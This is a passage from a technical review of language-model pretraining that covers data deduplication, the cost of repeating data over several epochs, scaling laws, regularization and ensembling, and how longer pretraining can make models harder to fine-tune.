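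Hernandez and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with rough numbers. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 on ordinary text, a model half that size has a loss of 2.2, and perfectly memorised text has a loss of zero. Suppose that memorising the repeated 10% of its training data leaves the larger model only as good as the smaller one on the other 90%. Its average training loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, which is lower than 2.0. Training minimises this average, so it favours memorisation even though the model gets worse at predicting new text.

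It is less clear that memorisation takes up so much of the model. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, so the 344-million-parameter model could store about 1.2 billion bits. The pool of repeated data that harmed it most held about 19 million bits, under 2% of that capacity. Either the estimate does not apply to ordinary training, or repeats also do harm in a way that does not depend on storage space.

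Linear regression suggests one such way. Chudnovsky and colleagues consider a target that depends on many features, of which the learner sees only m. All the noise comes from the unseen features, as it can in double descent. The training set has n unique examples and d repeated ones, with r copies of each. Much of the noise averages out over enough independent examples, but copies share the same noise. The variance of a sum of r independent noise terms is proportional to r, whereas for r identical terms it is proportional to r².

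The matrix C_u is the sum, over the unique examples, of each visible feature vector multiplied by its own transpose. C_d is the same sum for the d repeated examples, counting each once. With B = C_u + r C_d, the expected test error is

error = v × (1 + tr[B⁻¹ (C_u + r² C_d) B⁻¹])

Here v is the error directly from not seeing some features, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace term is the error from fitting the noise, expressed as a multiple of v. The table gives approximate values for 100 visible features, 9,000 unique examples and another 1,000 rows for the repeats.

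| Distinct examples in the 1,000 rows | Copies of each | Error from fitted noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

When ten examples are each repeated 100 times, each one affects the fit along its own direction about as much as the 9,000 unique examples combined. When one example is repeated 1,000 times, the model fits it almost exactly, but the damage is limited to one direction.

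The regression shows that a peak can occur without anything specific to language models, but it is less useful for predicting where the peak lies. With twice as much data of both kinds, the most harmful number of copies in the regression would roughly double, whereas in the language models the length of training made little difference to that number.

### What aggressive deduplication can cost

Removing every duplicate can also make a dataset worse. Penedo and colleagues started with about 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken over about ten years. They applied MinHash from the newest snapshot to the oldest, deleting documents that matched any in newer snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens. Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion of these tokens did little better than models trained on the same amount of text with the duplicates left in. Deduplicating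 each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better results.

To find out why, they looked at a snapshot from 2013, of which global deduplication had kept only a tenth. They trained one model on this tenth and another on the deleted text, after deduplicating it separately. The deleted text gave the better model. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. This may be because good pages tend to stay online for years, so newer snapshots also contained them. Global deduplication kept one copy of each, but removed the extra weight these pages had gained from appearing in many snapshots. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

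The experiment is only weak evidence that those smaller groups are safe to train on in full. The sample contained less than 2% of the 20 trillion tokens, so a page present in all 96 snapshots would appear about 1.7 times on average. A developer who trained on all 20 trillion tokens would repeat that page 96 times, which is not far from the number of repetitions that most harmed the 344-million-parameter model.

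*FineWeb2* (2025), which covers many languages, describes keeping one document from each group of duplicates and recording the group's size, so that developers can later give widely copied documents more weight. Deduplication generally improved the paper's models, but the gain varied widely between languages and had no clear relation to how much text each language had.

Deduplication can also remove documents that aren't duplicates. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) first used SimHash, a method that largely ignores word order, and found that it wrongly flagged different long documents as near copies. The project then stopped using SimHash to delete documents of more than 6,000 characters and searched those for long shared passages instead.

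Deleting passages correctly identified as duplicates can still remove useful information. Lee and colleagues point out that the words crediting an author often recur across documents, so deleting them could leave a model able to reproduce a text but not to name its author. A model also needs to memorise some facts to answer questions without looking them up. They did not test whether removing duplicates harms either ability.

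## How many times to repeat a limited dataset

Removing duplicates and pruning both leave a developer with fewer unique tokens (U), so a run of D training tokens takes more epochs (R = D/U). If a developer has a pool of 8 billion tokens and enough compute to train on 8 billion, using the whole pool takes one epoch, keeping the best quarter takes four, and keeping the best sixteenth takes sixteen. A later section covers whether better text is worth the extra repetition, which depends on how much repetition hurts performance.

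### The four-epoch result

Most advice on repetition goes back to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), which covers more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. In its best-known comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. With up to four passes, differences in downstream performance were also negligible.

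To describe how repeats lose value, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of training tokens in the scaling law with a smaller, effective number:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R₀ × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R₀)))

The fitted constant R₀ is about 15, so four epochs on the same data are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and sixteen are worth 10.5. No amount of repetition can be worth more than 16 epochs of fresh text.

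In the experiments, repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text for up to about four epochs. Four epochs became widely cited as a limit, but a developer who has no fresh text can gain from many more. With 100 million unique tokens, the run with the lowest loss used roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as the best single-epoch run, and about 7,000 times the compute.

The formula also doesn't account for the loss eventually rising with more epochs, as it did in the experiments. Its effective number of tokens can only grow with more epochs, so its predicted loss never rises. Muennighoff and colleagues left the rise out on purpose because they expected suitable regularization to prevent it.

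### The value and cost of a repeated token

As in the first section, Chai and Xiong compared training on repeated text with a single pass over the same text, to measure how much repeats help, and with an equally long run on fresh text, to measure how much worse repeats are than new data. Their main experiments trained five models of 23 to 361 million parameters on Common Crawl text, with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and 1 to 16 epochs. Losses are in bits per byte, meaning the loss is averaged over the bytes of the text instead of its tokens.

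To find the value of a repeated token, they first measured how each model's loss fell with fresh text. They could then look up how many fresh tokens, U_eq, would give the same loss as a repeated run:

value = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

A value of 1 means that repeated text was as good as fresh text, 0 means that it was useless, and a negative value means that it did harm. For example, a 59-million-parameter model that made two passes over 25 billion tokens matched the loss expected from 46.2 billion fresh tokens, so its second pass was worth (46.2 − 25)/25, or 0.85, of a pass over fresh text. These values are imprecise when the loss curve is flat. In this example, a change of up to 0.002 bits per byte in the loss could put the value anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

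In the main experiments, each token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. After eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 fresh tokens at 300 training tokens per parameter, but zero or less at 5 tokens per parameter.

The cost follows a simple rule. Compared with fresh text at equal compute, repetition raised the loss by

excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

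In words, z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. N includes the embedding parameters, which represent the individual tokens of the vocabulary. For a model with 100 million parameters and 0.5 billion unique tokens, or 5 per parameter, the rule gives:

| Epochs | Training tokens | z | Excess loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 billion | 0.2 | 0.004 |
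| 4 | 2 billion | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 4 billion | 1.4 | 0.029 |
| 16 | 8 billion | 3.0 | 0.066 |

Models of about this size had losses a little above 1 bit per byte, so the loss penalty for repetition is roughly 1% at four epochs and 6% at sixteen. The four-epoch case has 20 training tokens per parameter, the usual ratio, which helps explain why Muennighoff and colleagues found four epochs nearly as good as unique data.

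Chai and Xiong also define a critical epoch count, at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one:

critical epochs ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

Here N excludes the embedding parameters. The formula gives 5.5 epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. The measured counts were 4.0 to 5.3 at ratios up to 20 and 10.0 to 11.8 at 300, so the formula's estimates are slightly too high for short runs. Extra epochs also raise D/N, which the formula takes as input, so a developer with a fixed dataset has to solve for the number of epochs. With 5 unique tokens per parameter, the solution is about 6 epochs, ignoring the difference in how the two formulas count parameters.

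The critical count rises with the training budget because the harm from a repeat shrinks faster than the benefit of the fresh token it replaces. Consistent with this, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that in linear regression each of the first few epochs helps about as much as fresh data, and that larger datasets allow more epochs before repetition stops helping.

### Why loss eventually rises

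On the first pass, every example is new, so what the model learns from it tends to help with other text as well. On later passes, the model has already adjusted to each example, and more of what remains to be learned is specific to it. Training loss keeps falling, but held-out loss stops improving and then rises.

This can happen without the model memorising the whole dataset. A model can store roughly one unique token per parameter, according to the capacity estimate in the section on double descent. Chai and Xiong trained a 127-million-parameter model on about 8 unique tokens per parameter, and its loss still began to rise after 15 epochs.

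Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe the balance by counting repeated tokens as fully useful and adding a separate penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(UR)^b + P × (R − 1)^d × (N/U^g)^k

They fitted it to models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters trained for up to 16 epochs. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, d is about 1.7, so each further epoch does more damage than the last. The fitted constants give the following penalties for 0.5 billion unique tokens, here in the same units as the losses in the first section:

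| Epochs | Penalty for limited training | Overfitting penalty, 100 million parameters | Overfitting penalty, 400 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.004 | 0.028 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.018 | 0.116 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.064 | 0.416 |

Each time the number of epochs doubles, the penalty for limited training falls by about a quarter, while the overfitting penalty more than triples. The predicted loss is lowest at about 16 epochs for the smaller model and 7 for the larger one.

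Some of the overfitting differs from one model to the next. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models on 10 to 100 million unique tokens and found the lowest held-out loss after roughly 9 to 14 epochs at a fixed model size. Averaging the outputs of separately trained models reduced the later rise. They explain this with a simplified model in which the error of an ensemble of M members is

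error = shared error + (individual error − shared error)/M

The shared error comes from the data that all the members have in common. It stays bounded as training continues, while the unshared error grows, so averaging removes much of the late rise in error. In the theory, this growth occurs when there are exactly as many parameters as examples, which is also where double descent peaks. The theory is therefore better evidence for why averaging helps than for when a real language model will start to overfit.

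### Whether larger models tolerate fewer repeats

In 2023, *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* concluded that repetition harms larger models more. Other researchers have found no effect of size, or the opposite one. Chai and Xiong obtained all three results by changing which quantity stayed the same as the models grew:

| Quantity kept constant | Range of model sizes | Result on web text as models grew |
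|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | 127 million to 2 billion | Best number of epochs fell from 15.3 to 3.6 |
| Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | 23 million to 1.2 billion | Best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 |
| Training tokens per parameter (20), half from text repeated eight times | 45 million to 1.2 billion | Cost of repetition fell by a third |

The variable z accounts for all three. If the dataset stays the same, a larger N raises z, so each repeat does more harm. If the dataset grows with the model, N/U stays about the same, and so does the best number of epochs. The fall in the last row comes mainly from how Chai and Xiong counted parameters. They left out embeddings when they set the number of tokens per parameter, and embeddings make up a larger share of small models, so the small models had less data for their full size. A developer who moves from a small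 test model to a larger one should therefore reduce the number of epochs only if the dataset doesn't grow with the model.

The disagreement over how the number of tokens per parameter affects the value of repeats is harder to resolve. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that repeats lose value as this number rises, whereas Chai and Xiong found that they gain value. Qin et al.'s version of the effective-token formula lets R₀ vary. For a 100-million-parameter model, the fitted constants give an R₀ of about 15 with 5 unique tokens per parameter and 4 with 100. Qin et al. conclude that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters near the usual training length, and that larger models and longer runs call for fewer epochs.

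Chai and Xiong calculated the value of repeats directly from measured losses, while Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted formula that cannot represent harm from repeats. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, 21 of the 80 repeated runs that could be compared ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. However, Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, while Qin and colleagues tuned it. Weight decay probably helps most when unique data is scarce for the model's size, and this effect could be enough to reverse the trend.

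### Splitting compute between epochs and parameters

With a fixed dataset, a developer can also use extra compute to train a larger model. Training 100 million parameters for 16 epochs takes the same compute as training 400 million for 4, but the larger model's predicted loss is about 0.10 lower under the formula of Lovelace and colleagues. They tested this kind of prediction with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for 3 epochs had a perplexity of 17.7. Under the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, the best choice would have been 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, which gave a worse perplexity of 19.3. All these models used the same learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

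Muennighoff and colleagues advised putting slightly more of any extra compute into epochs than into parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to scaling constants that the earlier study took from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in loss among the earlier study's own single-epoch runs. Refitting them raised this to 99% and reversed the advice. However, the older advice held up in a test with hundreds of times more compute, where a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law suggested reached a lower loss on 25 billion unique tokens. The newer formula has not been tested at that scale.

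Chai and Xiong's results fall in between. They suggest increasing model size and the number of epochs together, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. For 0.5 billion unique tokens, their predicted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Using more compute than that raises the loss within the range they tested, though they think much larger models trained for fewer epochs might do better.

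### Stronger regularization and ensembles

These limits depend heavily on how the developer trains the model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the lowest loss achievable with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs for each. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together, loss fell steadily as model size increased. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters. For 1.4 billion it was 3.2, about 30 times the standard setting. Of the four model sizes, the two smaller did best with 16 epochs and the two larger with 8.

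Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. It also made single-epoch training worse, so it helps only when the data is repeated enough. With 250 million unique tokens, they predicted that the higher weight decay would start to help at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best configuration with a weight decay of 1.0 had 1 billion parameters and trained for 6 epochs, reaching a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the best configuration at 0.1, which had 3 billion parameters and trained for 2 epochs.

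The best weight decay also changes with the number of epochs, R. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) tuned hyperparameters for 110 combinations of dataset size, model size and epochs. The best weight decay grew as R^0.66, so quadrupling the epochs calls for about 2.5 times as much weight decay.

Ensembles allow still more repetition. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same data with different random seeds and averaged their outputs. They estimate that adding 300-million-parameter models without limit would bring the loss down toward 3.34, while enlarging a single model would bring it toward 3.43. Large ensembles did better when each member trained for about twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, since averaging cancels some of the extra overfitting. The best ensemble they trained, five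 models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much data. Their headline figure of 5.17 times comes from several successive extrapolations to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size.

An ensemble takes more compute to run, but Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. The compute needed for training is a bigger obstacle. Baron and colleagues estimate that a second model becomes worthwhile above about 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 training operations, where U is the number of unique tokens. For 0.5 billion unique tokens, slightly more than they tested, that is about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 100 times what it takes to train the 100-million-parameter model for 16 epochs. For most developers with that much data, tuning weight decay should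 come first.

Changing the text slightly on each pass also helps. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second training objective, predicting the next token with parts of the input randomly hidden. They estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data. Chai and Xiong randomly varied how the tokenizer split words. This raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte at 4 epochs but lowered it by 0.154 at 16, so it is useful only when the data is repeated many times.

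### The order and concentration of repeats

The spacing between repeats can change the final loss, even with the same model, dataset and number of epochs. Chai and Xiong divided a billion tokens into blocks and compared going through the whole dataset several times with repeating each block several times before moving on. Repeating blocks back to back raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, many times the increase from 16 well-spaced epochs in the earlier example. Shuffling the blocks within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

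Spacing probably matters because models forget. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, measured how much better a 100-million-parameter model predicted text it had trained on than new text. Most of this advantage disappeared after another 1 to 5 billion tokens of training. They then repeated 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics, mixed with varying amounts of web text. When each cycle through the mixture contained 0.85 billion tokens, accuracy on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 epochs. With 1.6 billion tokens per cycle, it peaked after about 175 epochs. The extra web text also made the data more diverse, so spacing may not be the only reason for the later peak.

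It is also slightly better to spread repeats over many documents. Chai and Xiong compared drawing half the training tokens from text that appeared twice with drawing a third from text that appeared four times. Both runs had the same length and the same number of distinct tokens, but the concentrated repeats raised the loss by 0.004 bits per byte. (The previous section covers the much greater harm from repeating a tiny part of the data hundreds of times.)

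The best number of epochs also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven sources, with 0.2 billion unique tokens from each. The loss on all seven improved for at least four epochs. By 16 epochs, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. More predictable text could generally be repeated fewer times without harm, so a developer who mixes sources should set the number of repeats for each one.

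## When longer pretraining makes a model worse after fine-tuning

A base model usually keeps improving as it trains on more fresh text, which avoids the drawbacks of repetition. But the extra pretraining can still make the model worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) named this effect catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*.

### The drop in OLMo-1B

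The developers of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about 1 billion parameters, published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six of these, from 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens, to follow instructions. One of their fine-tuning datasets, Anthropic-HH, contains 180,000 instructions with responses. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one with the best score on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model compares the fine-tuned model's responses with those of a reference model.

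Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better on every task. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 points lower on AlpacaEval than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2 points lower on general tests such as ARC (a set of school science questions), which brought it down to the level of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. When Springer and colleagues instead trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the image scores, but some of the text scores fell.

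Longer pretraining can therefore harm a fine-tuned model in two ways. The model may lose more of its general ability, which researchers call forgetting, or do worse at the task it was fine-tuned for. OLMo-1B showed both problems after instruction tuning but only forgetting after image training.

The evidence from OLMo-1B is fairly thin. The differences are small, only one of the six checkpoints lies beyond the peak, and all come from a single pretraining run, so noise between runs could explain part of the drop. The researchers found no such drop in OLMo-7B when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B peaked at about 2,000. Larger models may be less prone to this decline, or they may need more tokens before it begins. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio at which OLMo-1B peaked.

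### How the damage outgrows the gain

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights a short distance from where pretraining left them. By then the pretraining loss is near the bottom of a valley, where the slope is close to zero, so the damage from a small move depends mainly on how sharply the valley curves. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the approximation

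rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature

Here distance is how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and curvature is measured in the direction of that move. If longer pretraining increases the curvature, the same amount of fine-tuning does more damage.

Meanwhile, each doubling of the data improves the base model less than the previous one. Suppose its loss falls from 2.50 to 2.46 to 2.43 over two doublings, while the damage from fine-tuning grows from 0.05 to 0.08 to 0.14. The loss after fine-tuning is then 2.55, 2.54 and 2.57. This loss follows a U-shaped curve because it falls while the base model improves faster than the damage grows, and rises afterwards.

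These figures are invented, but Springer and colleagues found such curves in models of 15 to 90 million parameters pretrained on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They first added random noise to the weights, which tests sensitivity without involving any particular task. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models pretrained for longer. As the number of pretraining tokens increased, perplexity after the noise fell and then rose. With more noise, the rise began at fewer tokens.

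Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. The weights moved a distance roughly proportional to the learning rate, regardless of how long the model had been pretrained. Models with longer pretraining therefore lost more from moves of about the same size.

Springer and colleagues also proved that the U-shape occurs in a simple linear network, which multiplies its input by two d × d matrices and learns to reproduce a target matrix. Pretraining learns the target's features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss. Each of the two matrices stores the feature as a vector of length √σ, which multiplies any noise in the other matrix. If the noise in each weight has variance γ², each matrix's noise adds dγ²σ to the expected loss. The net effect of learning the feature, once the noise is added, is

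change in loss = 2dγ²σ − σ²

For 2dγ² = 1, the formula gives:

| Strength of the new feature | Loss removed by learning it | Loss added by noise | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | −12 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |

Every new feature helps when there is no noise, but with noise, features weaker than 2dγ² do more harm than good. Pretraining learns these weak features last, so the harm appears only late in training.

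Fine-tuning can have a similar effect in this network. It moves each learned feature to the strength t that the new task requires and leaves unlearned features at zero. An unlearned feature adds σ² to the pretraining loss, while a learned feature moved to t adds (t − σ)². Having learned the feature therefore results in a higher pretraining loss if t is more than twice σ. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delays the turning point, but the model then fits the new task less well.

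The theory explains only forgetting. Longer pretraining gives the linear network more features to use for the new task, so the theory can't explain why OLMo-1B also got worse at following instructions. Curvature helps explain why sensitivity grows, but it predicts the size of the damage poorly because the formula is accurate only for small changes to the weights. Springer and colleagues measured a loss well above the formula's prediction after fine-tuning on a news classification task, while Watts and colleagues usually found a loss below the prediction after fine-tuning on computer code.

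### The size of the fine-tuning steps

A lower learning rate during fine-tuning changes the weights less and so does less damage, but it may also leave the model worse at the new task. Springer and colleagues tested this trade-off by choosing the learning rate that gave the best result on the fine-tuning task. With enough pretraining, the 30-million-parameter model's perplexity on general web text still rose in four of the six tasks shown, and its perplexity on the fine-tuning task itself rose in two.

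Whether longer pretraining makes a model worse after fine-tuning depends on how the best fine-tuning learning rate changes as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, the smaller weight updates compensate for the model's greater sensitivity to changes in its weights. If it stays the same, performance eventually gets worse on both the fine-tuning task and general tasks.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters at a range of learning rates and compared them at the same training loss on the instruction data. The models trained at lower rates kept more of their general ability, and their internal representations changed less. This supports using the lowest learning rate that still gives good results on the new task. However, because the models were matched on training loss, the comparison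 does not show whether they were equally good at following new instructions.

Watts and colleagues tested more rigorously whether a badly chosen learning rate causes the decline. They fine-tuned models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². Among the runs that reached a given loss on the new task, they selected the one with the least forgetting. For 60-million-parameter models trained in the usual way, even the best result often got worse with further pretraining. The decline in small models is therefore not just a result of poor tuning. Springer co-wrote the paper, so the study is not a fully independent replication.

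### Whether learning-rate decay is the cause

The OLMo-1B checkpoints come from one run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the checkpoint trained on the most tokens also had the lowest learning rate. Rofin and colleagues argue that this decay, more than the number of tokens, makes a model fragile.

The argument starts from how gradient descent behaves in a valley of the loss. With learning rate η and curvature h, each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step lands farther away on the other side, so training cannot settle there. A lower learning rate raises this limit and lets the model settle in a sharper valley. The rule is exact only for simple gradient descent, and language models are trained with more complicated optimisers.

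Rofin and colleagues measured sensitivity to noise in public checkpoints of five language models. Two of them, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sensitivity in both models stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply once it began to fall. SmolLM3 also began to forget much more after fine-tuning at that point. This is only a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, and developers often change the data mixture in the same final phase.

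In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on the same data with and without learning rate decay. They tuned the fine-tuning learning rate for each model and averaged its scores on three tests. The table compares the models without decay with the best of those with decay.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Difference before fine-tuning (points) | Difference after fine-tuning (points) |
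|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 350 billion | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion | 500 billion | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | −1.5 | +0.7 |

Skipping learning-rate decay improves scores after fine-tuning only slightly, and not on every test. On MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter model without decay scored 42.7, while the best model with decay scored 43.7. But models without decay scored higher on average in all three comparisons, and also when the researchers added another stage of training before fine-tuning. The experiment supports the claim that decay makes models harder to fine-tune, but it doesn't show whether training on more tokens at a constant learning rate would do the same.

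Springer and colleagues' small models seem to contradict the claim that learning-rate decay is the main cause, because sensitivity grew with the number of tokens even though every run ended with a learning rate of zero. But the decay lasted as long as the run, so longer runs also made more updates at low learning rates. Watts and colleagues found that the length of the decay matters. In a 192-billion-token run, decaying over only the last 5% gave the best trade-off between learning code and forgetting, although decaying over the last 20% gave the best base model.

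None of these experiments varies the number of tokens while keeping the number of updates at a low learning rate fixed. The closest evidence comes from SmolLM3, whose sensitivity stayed flat as tokens accumulated during the constant-learning-rate phase. This favours learning-rate decay over token count as the explanation. The distinction matters less for a developer using an ordinary schedule, because a longer run usually includes a longer decay too.

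Comparing base models fairly still requires complete annealing, but the schedule that gives the lowest loss may not give the best fine-tuned model. If a developer plans to fine-tune, the data-volume curve should show performance after fine-tuning, with the learning rate tuned separately at each pretraining size.

### Tests at more ordinary training lengths

*EvoLM* avoids the problem of unfinished schedules, because every model in it completed its learning-rate decay. After pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter models trained on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. They then received supervised fine-tuning on mathematics problems and reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. As in the base models, the gains soon levelled off, and some scores outside mathematics fell beyond 160 tokens per parameter:

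| Pretraining tokens | Mathematics, one answer | Other reasoning, one answer | Other reasoning, majority of 16 answers | Other reasoning, any of 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 18.0% | 27.5% | 31.0% | 65.3% |
| 160 billion | 17.5% | 28.2% | 31.6% | 64.9% |
| 320 billion | 20.1% | 28.3% | 29.9% | 62.6% |

The declines are about 2 points, and the two scores based on a single answer did not fall, which is better evidence of a plateau than of harm. There also seems to be no universal limit, since OLMo-1B kept improving far beyond 160 tokens per parameter. At equal pretraining compute, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens scored 20.1% on mathematics, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion scored 15.7%. A developer who avoided long pretraining for fear of catastrophic overtraining would have chosen the worse model here.

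*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found no decline. The paper covers models of ten sizes, trained on roughly 200 million to 52 billion tokens and then fine-tuned to solve puzzles. At each size, stronger base models consistently did better after fine-tuning. These runs are much shorter than OLMo-1B's, so the result does not rule out a decline after longer pretraining.

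Longer pretraining does not make every kind of network more fragile. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) examines whether small disturbances during fine-tuning lead a model to a different solution. Longer pretraining made small image models more stable, but it could make language models, including OLMo, less stable. The paper suggests that this may be due to overfitting to the pretraining data, but that explanation is speculative.

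### Poorly matched data and plentiful fine-tuning data

Researchers had found conflicts between pretraining and later tasks well before 2025, and sensitive weights don't explain all of them. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of models trained on Python code, one pretrained on text and the other trained from scratch, starting with random weights. Pretraining helped greatly when code was scarce, but with plenty of code, small pretrained models could end up worse than those trained from scratch. The researchers called this ossification, because pretraining seemed to leave the weights less able to adapt. It is almost the reverse of catastrophic overtraining, in which the weights change too easily and the model loses what it knew.

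*Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) reports on more than 4,800 experiments with image models. As accuracy on the pretraining task rose, accuracy on later tasks levelled off, at a point that differed between tasks. In some cases, the training settings that gave the best later results lowered pretraining accuracy. What a model learns in order to predict the pretraining labels may not be what another task needs.

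The match between pretraining and fine-tuning data also mattered in machine translation. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues pretrained models on text in different languages and fine-tuned them to translate. When the pretraining text suited the language pair, translation scores rose predictably with more pretraining. With a poor match, the scores could fluctuate or fall even though the loss on the translations kept improving, so a developer who looked only at the loss would have missed the problem.

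A poor match may also explain why the chemical models of Sagawa and Kojima got worse on many tasks. The decline appeared even with the pretrained weights frozen, so fine-tuning cannot have caused it. Other developers can start with the same frozen-weight test, which takes little compute. If the scores still decline, the problem lies in what the model learned during pretraining.

### Preventing the damage

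Some remedies make the base model less sensitive to changes in its weights. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Before each update, SAM moves the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This roughly doubles the compute for each update. In a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 with the standard optimiser, when both versions reached the same loss on the code. A higher peak learning rate also reduced forgetting.

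SAM takes less compute if the developer uses it only near the end of training. Watts and colleagues took a version of OLMo-2-1B that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, once with SAM and once with the standard optimiser. The SAM version was slightly worse before fine-tuning (42.9 against 43.2 on the pretraining tests). After fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets and one instruction dataset, it had lost 22% to 35% less of its general ability than the standard version. The result for a fourth dataset, on music, is less clear, because the paper's results section reports greater robustness on all four datasets but its conclusion reports no improvement on music.

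SAM also helped with quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Quantisation also changes the weights, and it damaged the small models much more after long pretraining. With 4-bit weights, the SAM version of OLMo-2-1B lost 40% less performance than the standard one.

Developers who start from a finished base model can make the change to new data less abrupt. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes two ways to do this with OLMo-1B checkpoints. One moves gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss. The other, called replay, mixes a fixed share of pretraining examples into fine-tuning. Both reduced the damage from overtraining while keeping strong performance on the new task, so the size of the decline depends on the fine-tuning method as well as the base model.

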